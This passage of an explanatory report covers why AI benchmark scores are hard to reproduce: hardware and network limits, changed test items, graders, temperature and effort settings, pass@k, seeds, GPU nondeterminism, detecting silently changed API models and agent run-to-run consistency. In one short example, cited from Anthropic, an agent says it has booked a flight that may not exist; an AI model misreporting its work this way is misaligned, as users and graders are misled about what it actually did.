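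Restricting internet access can also block documentation and downloads that an honest solution would use, which may explain some of that drop. Either way, a gap of 14 or 21 points is larger than most gaps between competing models. If a report states only that "the model had internet access", readers can't tell which sites the evaluator blocked or whether the project's history was available. The report should include both details and the date of the run, since websites change.

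### Anthropic's experiment on computing resources

In 2026 Anthropic measured how much the hardware allowance alone could change an agent's score. Its staff had noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing setup.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task, but evaluators can enforce those amounts differently. Container software lets them set a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and it kills any container that reaches the limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

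Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The article gives these results for three of the six:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
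| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot explain the whole gain. The added resources also let agents install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests.

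The evaluator's choice of memory limit can favor some models over others, as one statistical task shows. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and can succeed under the same limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. When Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points. Someone comparing single runs could easily miss a difference that small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

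These effects are smaller than the largest scaffold effects that Epoch AI reports, but they can exceed the gap between neighboring models on a leaderboard. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It recommends specifying both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit for each task. If a report gives only "4 GB of memory", an outsider can't tell whether a container could briefly use 5 GB.

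Time limits can have the same effect, since slower hardware or a slow API leaves an agent less time to work. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, though they did not measure this. Outsiders usually cannot reserve hardware for their tests as a developer can, so they may need to run a test on several days to average out the variation.

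Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. That version gives agents eight hours per task, a limit that frontier models rarely or never reach. But some models still reach the cap on output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and struggled to stay within its cap. The maintainers say a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might have helped, but they had not turned it on.

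### Changes to the test itself

Developers sometimes run only part of a benchmark. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a model solves 70% of those 477 problems. Its score on all 500 could range from 66.8%, if it failed all the missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. With a list of the missing problems, an outsider can run the same subset or test the model on the remaining 23.

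Maintainers also remove and rewrite items. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0. Two were so easy that all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Removing tasks like these lowers every strong model's score, even though the models have not changed.

Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show what evaluators must do after an update, which few benchmarks make as clear. A change to the first number (the 4 in 4.0.0) means they must run the models again, because the tasks or the agent's environment have changed. A change to the second means they only need to regrade the saved outputs. A change to the third, which covers matters such as documentation, means they can keep their old scores.

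A developer may have good reason to leave tasks out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A score that excludes those tasks may measure ability better, but nobody can compare it with a score on the full set unless the developer lists the tasks it removed.

Changing the answer format creates a new test, even if every question keeps its subject. ProtocolQA, by the research organization FutureHouse, is a multiple-choice test about correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reports in its o1 system card that it rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers, which it considered harder and more realistic. Without the options, a model cannot pick the right answer by luck or by eliminating the others, so the new scores are not comparable with multiple-choice scores.

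An outsider could try to recreate OpenAI's version by deleting the options from the original questions, but would miss any changes OpenAI made to the wording and would still have to work out how to grade the answers. A multiple-choice grader only has to match a letter, while a grader of written answers has to decide whether "shorten the incubation" is close enough to a reference answer that gives an exact time. To make this test repeatable, a developer would have to publish the rewritten questions, the reference answers and the grading method, or give them to someone who can repeat the test in private.

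### The grader

The simplest grader is a rule in the harness's code, and the commit identifies it. Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the model's program, and those tests can be wrong. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the instructions specified code for the PostgreSQL database, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. An outsider who re-ran the task faithfully would have reproduced the error.

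For agents, the report should specify whether the grader checked the agent's final message, the final state of the system, or both. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. A grader that checks only the final message would mark this as a success, whether or not the booking exists in the database.

If the grader is a model, outsiders need its snapshot ID for the same reason they need the tested model's. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can change a score considerably. Outsiders also need the snapshot ID of the model that plays the user in tau-bench, because a user who explains a problem clearly makes the task easier.

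A model grader includes more than the model snapshot. Its prompt determines whether it sees the reference answer and whether it can give partial credit. The rubric, a list of points an answer must contain, can be strict or lenient. The evaluator also has to decide what happens if the grader refuses or returns something the program cannot read. A harness may fill in some of these details by default. The introductory example in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation calls a model-based scorer without specifying which model grades the answers, so that file alone would not be enough to reproduce the scores.

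When people grade the answers, an outsider cannot use the same graders, but the developer can publish their qualifications, their instructions, how many of them graded each answer and how often they disagreed. It should also disclose whether the graders knew which model had written each answer, since knowing could bias them. If the developer used a model to imitate human graders, it should report how often the model and the human graders agreed on a sample of answers.

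### A worked example

Suppose a developer writes an open-ended laboratory test and runs it in Inspect. The tested model can run code in a container, and a second model grades its answers. The evaluation and the hashes below are invented, but Inspect and the grader snapshot are real.

| Identifier | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Harness repository and commit | UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai, commit 7d41c0… | How the program sends requests, runs tools and calls the grader |
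| Evaluation repository and commit | example-lab/protocol-test, commit b93e5a… | The prompts, scaffold and scoring code |
| Task version | protocol_open, version 2 | Which published form of the test the score belongs to |
| Dataset revision | example-lab/protocol-items, revision 41fa88…, 108 items | The wording, order and number of the items |
| Container digest | sha256:c20d7e… | The operating system, programs and files that the agent starts with |
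| Grader snapshot | gpt-5-2025-08-07, with its prompt and rubric in the evaluation repository | The model that grades the answers and its instructions |

A real record should print every hash in full and use hashes even where a simpler name exists. A repository's "main" branch changes whenever someone adds code, and an image labeled "latest" can be replaced with another under the same label. A container digest is a hash of the image, so a different image would have a different digest.

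An outsider would first download both repositories at the listed commits, then install the software libraries from a lock file, which lists the exact version of each. Without that file, the installer may pick newer versions, as it can with Inspect Evals. The outsider would then load the dataset at the listed revision and start the container from its digest.

Before paying for a full run, the outsider can generate the prompt for one item and compare it with the developer's prompt for the same item. Any difference, even a line break, means the setups differ. The outsider can also grade a few of the developer's saved answers. If many of these grades differ from the developer's, the cause is more likely to be the grader or its settings than the tested model.

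The six identifiers leave out several conditions that the evaluator sets when starting the run, so the developer has to list the network rules, the time and token limits, and both resource settings for the container. It must also make sure that the commits match the code that ran. If someone edits a prompt just before the run and forgets to commit the change, the published commit won't contain the prompt that produced the score. The developer can prevent this by setting the harness not to start while there are uncommitted changes.

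## Sampling settings, reasoning effort and number of attempts

Two people can install the same harness, tasks and container and still run different tests, because each chooses some settings when starting the run. These settings control how the model picks each token, how long it can work on an item and how many attempts it gets.

### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software running the model turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T):

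pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities at three temperatures are:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of A approaches 100%. A temperature of exactly 0 would require dividing by zero, so at that setting programs pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

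Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, A and B together reach 91%, so C is removed and A's share rises to 73%. At a temperature of 2, A and B reach only 81%, so C stays. This assumes the software applies the temperature first, as most does. A similar setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.

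### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many of the newest reasoning models don't let users change these settings. Anthropic dropped them with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave them out. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove temperature and top-p unless they set reasoning effort to "none", a level that two of its models don't offer. AWS's *Request and Response* and Anthropic's *Release notes* indicate that some older models are more flexible.

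| Model | Can users set temperature or top-p? |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, but only one of the two |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No; some values cause an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |

OpenAI also tells users to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on. Outsiders therefore can't test GPT-6 Astra on MMLU the way the benchmark's creators did, by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D.

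For a model like this, the evaluator should report that temperature and top-p were at the provider's defaults and could not be changed. For example, Vals AI, an independent model tester, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as "Default" in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), along with a limit of 128,000 output tokens and an effort level of "max".

If an evaluator reports a temperature of 0 for one of these models, readers should ask how the evaluator sent the request. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature as "Ignored" for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator could send temperature 0 through OpenRouter, receive normal answers and publish a setting that never took effect.

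### Output and context limits

The maximum output length caps the number of tokens in one reply. When the model reaches the cap, the reply ends, even in the middle of a sentence. Suppose an item asks how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 15, plus 6 loose ones. The model writes "12 × 15 = 180, and 180 + 6 =" and hits the cap. Its reasoning is correct, but a harness that takes the last number in the reply as the answer will extract 6 and mark the item wrong.

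Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much this can matter. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and changed only the cap:

| Cap (tokens) | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

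In a separate run with the model's thinking mode on, accuracy at the 256-token cap was 8.4%. The reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for an answer.

No frontier developer would use caps this low, but current models also write far more. On Claude Fable 5.2, thinking counts toward the output limit, so a reply can end before any visible text appears. Anthropic marks such replies with a stop reason, so a harness can count them. Verma asks evaluators to publish the cap, the range of actual reply lengths, the share of replies that hit the cap and the conditions that ended a reply. The share that hit the cap is the most useful of these to a reader, because a low score with many truncated replies may be weak evidence of low ability.

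A model also has a context window, which limits its input and output together. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, and OpenAI allows up to 922,000 as input and 128,000 as output. A long agent task can fill even this window. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has dealt with this by summarizing earlier work, which can lose details. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental option that lets the model keep notes and search earlier windows. Two people could run the same version of Codex with different memory systems, so evaluators who use Codex should report whether the option was on.

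### Effort levels and thinking budgets

Even if evaluators can't set a temperature, they can usually control how much a model reasons. Some models accept a thinking budget, which is the number of tokens the model can use for reasoning. Others accept only an effort level, such as "low" or "high". Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a budget, but Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request includes one, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, so an outsider can't test the newer model under the budget reported for the older one.

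Effort levels are less exact. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model may skip thinking on simple questions at low and medium effort. An agent also makes fewer tool calls at lower effort.

Two tests that leave the reasoning effort level unset can run at different levels, because the default varies by model. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 at their defaults would test the newer model at a lower setting. The default can also be hard to find. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks the company to list at least the default and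 accepted levels on each model's page.

The same reasoning effort level can mean different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic warns that it calibrated Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's. Levels are even less comparable between companies. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort* describes a programming library that translates one scale into each provider's setting, which is called `reasoning.effort` at OpenAI and `thinkingLevel` on Gemini, but this translation can't make "high" equal across companies. An evaluator can make the comparison clearer by publishing the average number of output tokens per item.

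The requested reasoning effort may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that OpenRouter ignored its own `reasoning.effort` field on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026. Anyone who used only that field to compare low and high effort before then probably ran the default level both times.

OpenAI's recent models have a "pro" reasoning mode, which OpenRouter lists as a separate setting from effort. OpenAI and Anthropic also let a program change the effort level partway through a conversation, so a single effort level may not describe a whole agent run.

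More reasoning effort doesn't always produce a higher score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first reported that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, at max effort. Two days later, the company corrected this to high effort. An outsider who had followed the first version would have spent more and probably scored lower.

### Combining several attempts

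The number of attempts can change what a score means. A developer that reports pass@1 estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, while one that reports pass@k estimates how often at least one of k attempts does.

To calculate pass@k for one item, an evaluator generates n samples, at least as many as k, and counts the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n−c, k) ways to choose k samples that are all wrong. The chance that a random group contains a correct one is therefore:

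pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

With 3 correct answers in 10 samples, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For pass@5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers. That gives 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark's score is the average over all items.

Calculating the result as 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%, produces an estimate that is too low on average, because it treats 30% as the true success rate when that figure is itself an estimate from ten samples. The evaluator should publish n along with k, since a larger n gives a more precise estimate.

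Readers can't convert a benchmark's pass@1 into pass@k either, because items differ in difficulty. On SRE-Bench, which tests software reverse engineering, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the model had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them, so it must have failed some tasks almost every time. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, which means it solved nearly every task at least once.

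Pass@k suits tasks where the user can check each attempt, for example by running a program's tests. It is less informative when the user can't check the answers, because they wouldn't know which answer to believe.

Majority voting avoids this problem by submitting the most common answer. With the same ten samples, three of them correct, the vote is wrong if the other seven all give the same answer. If those seven are split among four answers, with at most two samples each, the correct answer wins with three votes. The model's pass@1 is 30% in both cases. Voting works best for short answers, since two correct programs or essays will rarely match word for word.

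A developer can also have a scoring model choose one of the answers. On this item, a scoring model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would succeed about 30% of the time, while a perfect one would always succeed. The result therefore depends on both models, so outsiders need the scoring model's snapshot and prompt to repeat it.

People often call this method best-of-N, but Ortin uses that term for the best result observed among N runs. That figure depends on knowing the benchmark's results, which a user wouldn't have when choosing an answer. Developers should explain who or what chose the answer instead of relying on the label.

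Measures such as pass@5 can also make similar models look different. In a hypothetical example from Ortin, two models average 52.9% and 54.0% over 100 runs, but their pass@5 scores are 90.3% and 94.8%. The second model varies more from run to run, so it gains more from extra attempts.

An outsider can't make up for an undisclosed method by repeating the test more often. In *ReproBridge*, a study of reproducing machine learning experiments, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) write a measured score as Y = μ + D + ε, where μ is the expected score under the intended procedure, D is the shift caused by departing from that procedure, and ε is chance. Averaging many runs shrinks ε but leaves D unchanged. If the developer took the best of 32 attempts and the outsider runs single attempts, the outsider's average will converge on the wrong score. When the number of repetitions was unspecified, Wang and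 colleagues also required the people reproducing results to choose it before they saw a score, so that they couldn't keep running the test until the result matched.

### The footnotes to GPT-6 Astra's scores

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra contains dozens of scores, but only some of its footnotes are detailed enough for an outsider to follow.

| Scores | Settings OpenAI gives | Could an outsider set the same ones? |
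|---|---|---|
| All evaluations | The highest score "at any effort" | Only by trying every level, because the note doesn't identify the best one |
| ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% | OpenAI's harness for the Responses API, with two settings changed | No, because the footnote doesn't identify the two settings |
| FrontierCode 1.1: 64.5% on the extended set, 53.3% on the main set | The text of an added developer message | Yes, for the message |
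| HealthBench Professional: 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.4 as grader, scores adjusted for length, Claude Opus 5 for refused requests | Mostly, but the footnote gives no grader snapshot |

The first note affects every row of the results. Astra has five effort levels, and the best one may differ from test to test, so a user who picks one level may not match all the scores. Taking the highest score also favors lucky runs. If all five levels were equally good and chance gave each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

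Trying all five effort levels is also expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $2.72 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort and $3.76 at max. OpenAI also says in the note that it ran its own models in its research environment or through the API, but not which scores came from each. Outsiders can use only the API.

On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar environments, OpenAI says the two changes better match real use and don't specifically target the benchmark. That may be true, but outsiders can't measure how much the changes raised the score unless OpenAI names them, which would take one sentence.

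The FrontierCode footnote is much better because OpenAI prints the message, so an outsider can send the same text through the API. The message tells the model to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions, and OpenAI says it did not optimize the message for the test. The footnote applies only to Astra, so the message may account for some of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.6% on the extended set. Running Astra with and without the message would show whether it does.

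In the HealthBench footnote, OpenAI discloses that Claude Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 refused, so the score partly reflects a different model. An outsider can use the same arrangement, since AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 as a valid fallback. But the footnote doesn't give the number of refusals, which can make a large difference to the score. When independent organizations tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, some of their requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the fallback rate at 100% on ProgramBench, so that result didn't measure Fable 5 at all.

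Knowing the right settings wouldn't help outsiders reproduce some of the cybersecurity scores. OpenAI ran ExploitBench on Astra without the model's production safeguards, and the version OpenAI launched refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

Outsiders should also check the scores a developer lists for its rivals. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 21.4%, while Anthropic reported 24.7%. According to Vellum, the standard errors on Anthropic's results were 3.5 to 4.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. The number of attempts may also have differed. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.0%, which matches its score on a public leaderboard that uses three runs per task in Claude Code, while Anthropic reported 29.0%.

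A complete statement of these settings can fit in a footnote. For a test of Astra, it might read: "gpt-6-astra, Responses API, xhigh effort, standard mode, default temperature and top-p (not settable), 128,000 output tokens, 0.3% of replies cut off, one attempt per task, average of four runs." These values are invented, but an outsider could either set each one or check it against a new run.

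## Seeds, system fingerprints and the variation that remains

An outsider who copies every setting in a footnote like that one will still usually get a different score, because chance affects each run. Programs base their random choices on a seed, so publishing the seed lets outsiders reproduce some parts of an evaluation, but usually not the output of a model behind an API.

### What a seed fixes

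Harnesses use seeds to shuffle answer options, choose the solved examples in a prompt or pick a subset of the items. Developers should publish these seeds, because they work with any model and take one line to report. A seed reproduces the same choices only if the data stays in the same order, and the order had changed when Batzner and colleagues repeated HELM's Entity Matching test.

A sampling seed fixes the random numbers the serving software uses to draw tokens, but not the probabilities of those tokens. In the earlier example with three tokens and a temperature of 1, token A had a probability of 66.52%. A simple sampler generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.6652. If the seed produces 0.6651, the sampler picks A. But if a slight change in the calculation lowers A's probability to 66.50%, the sampler picks B with the same seed.

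At a temperature of 0, the software doesn't choose tokens at random, so a sampling seed has no effect. The output should then be the same every time, but it often isn't.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

A model computes each logit by adding up many products, and the computer rounds as it goes. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds the 4s one at a time, it gets 1,004 each time, rounds that to 1,000, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of the additions can still change the last few.

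The operations that generate text on a graphics processor (GPU) don't normally depend on which of its many cores finishes first. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results. The paper showed that a common explanation for the remaining variation, that cores may finish their work in a different order each time, is mostly wrong.

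The same prompt can produce slightly different logits depending on how many requests the server is handling, which users can't see or control. Servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum on its own. If it is small, the software splits each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then combines their partial totals. Splitting the sums changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

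Rounding differences usually leave the most likely token unchanged, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Each later token depends on the text so far, so one changed word can change the rest of the answer. The model may still choose the same letter on a multiple-choice question, but an agent that runs a different command may then work with different files.

### Thinking Machines Lab's experiment

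Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

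The researchers then replaced the routines that do the sums with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical.

The replacement made the model slower. In a separate test, a server with one GPU and the smaller model Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. With the batch-invariant routines it took 55 seconds, or 42 after the researchers improved one of them. They had put little effort into speed, so a provider might do better, but even a 10% slowdown would be expensive for a company serving millions of users. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the same work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, an open-source program for running open-weight models.

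Batch-invariant routines make a model repeatable only on one setup, because a different GPU or software version may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. Verma ran models in a single serving program and changed only its attention backend, the component that relates each token to earlier ones, and the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Rounding caused only part of that variation, since the programs also had different default settings. Anyone who publishes a score for an open-weight model should therefore name the serving program, its version and the GPU.

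Identical text is also a stricter standard than most re-runs need. Verma distinguishes it from getting the same result on each task and from getting the same average. Someone checking whether a model scores about 62% needs only a stable average, which a developer can provide without slowing down its servers.

### OpenAI's seed parameter and system fingerprint

OpenAI added a seed parameter to its API in November 2023. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) described the feature as a beta that would give "(mostly) consistent outputs" for two models, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. To get consistent outputs, users had to send the same seed, prompt and settings each time, then check that the responses carried the same system fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other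 configuration options (OpenAI, 2023).

OpenAI promised only a "best effort" at repeatability. A changed fingerprint meant that something on OpenAI's side had changed, but users couldn't tell whether it was the weights or just the server setup. Outputs could also differ when the fingerprint stayed the same, because batch size can vary from moment to moment under a single configuration, which can affect the results.

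OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the API that introduced the seed and the fingerprint, listed both as deprecated in late November 2026, a warning not to rely on them. The page's sample response from gpt-6.2-astra has no fingerprint. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for new projects, but a user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, reports finding no way to set a seed in that API. Someone replies that a seed is pointless if the model's predictions differ on every run.

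Other companies never offered both a seed and a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the serving configuration. In 2025, Google's Gemini API accepted a seed but returned no fingerprint, and Anthropic's API offered neither. Outsiders could not have used the sampling seeds behind a score in Anthropic's API even if the company had published them.

If a developer's log contains two different system fingerprints, readers know that the configuration changed partway through the evaluation. But OpenAI's reference page lists no setting for requesting an earlier configuration, so an outsider whose run returns a fingerprint that isn't in the log can't switch back to the configuration the developer used.

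### Detecting a changed model behind the same name

Without a fingerprint, outsiders can look for changes by comparing a model's outputs at two times. Outputs vary even when the model hasn't changed, so outsiders need a statistical test to tell whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap test for APIs that return token probabilities. It sends a one-letter prompt, "x", and asks for a single token of output. The API returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The test repeats this request in both periods, averages the log probabilities for each token, and calculates how far apart the averages are:

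S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the earlier and later periods. To test whether S is unusually large, the program shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a larger S.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. Some of the changes were as slight as one step of further training. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a test gives a higher value to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They estimated the cost of running each test every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices:

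| What the test compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| The text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, nearly all of which served open-weight models. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, but GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure did. The researchers asked some of the providers about the changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

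Most APIs don't return token probabilities. The researchers could get them from only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, so some of the same researchers designed a test that needs only the output text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how they find prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. They send many short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a small change to the model tends to break the near-tie, after which the model returns the same token every time. The test relies on the same instability that makes exact re-runs difficult.

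With five of these prompts and three samples of each, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI confirmed one of these in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

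A provider that sends only some requests to another model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports experiments in which 10% of requests went to the previous release of the requested model. The test detected the substitution 33% to 69% of the time with 200 requests, depending on the setup, and 62% to 93% of the time with 400. But on long replies from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%.

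The cheapest tests don't suit many of the newest frontier models, because their APIs restrict access to token probabilities or the temperature setting. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also couldn't test two models on Amazon Bedrock because the service hid the models' reasoning, which included the first token of the output. For such models, outsiders may have to compare full replies or benchmark scores, which costs more and can miss small changes.

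All of these tests also need a sample from before the change. An outsider who starts monitoring in June can't tell whether the model changed between a developer's test in March and its release in May. Along with the score, the developer could publish its model's replies to a few fixed prompts, each run perhaps 50 times. Outsiders could then spend a few cents to compare the model they can reach with the one the developer tested. If the replies didn't match, they would know before paying for a full re-run that they might be testing something different, though they wouldn't know the cause.

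### How much agents vary from run to run

Small differences between an agent's runs can grow, because each action affects the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the same agent gets the same result twice. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks: GAIA, whose tasks involve browsing the web and handling files, and the airline tasks of tau-bench. It used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, but only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

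Their protocol repeats every task five times. They set the temperature to 0 so that any variation would come from causes such as batching. The reasoning models didn't support this setting and ran at their defaults, so their results also include variation from ordinary random sampling.

The researchers define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as C = (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. The researchers then average C over all the tasks.

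Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 for the 15 agents. These scores are easier to interpret as rates of disagreement between runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals (1 − C)/2, where C is the consistency score. An agent with a score of 0.87 would therefore get a different result on about 6% or 7% of tasks from one run to the next, and an agent with 0.55 on about 23%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because estimates from only a few attempts tend to overstate consistency.

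More accurate agents aren't always much more consistent. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.795, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.829 for the newer model. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80, because failing every time also counts as consistent.

An early version of the study understated consistency because its formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. Anyone with the pass or fail result of each attempt could have made the same correction without rerunning the agents.

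An average score doesn't reveal this kind of variation. Suppose two agents both average 70% on 100 tasks. One always fails the same 30 tasks, so its score never changes. The other has a 70% chance of solving each task, so its score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. The same researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, asks evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs. It also argues that evaluators shouldn't present a single run as proof of a reliable capability.

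### Judging whether a re-run agrees

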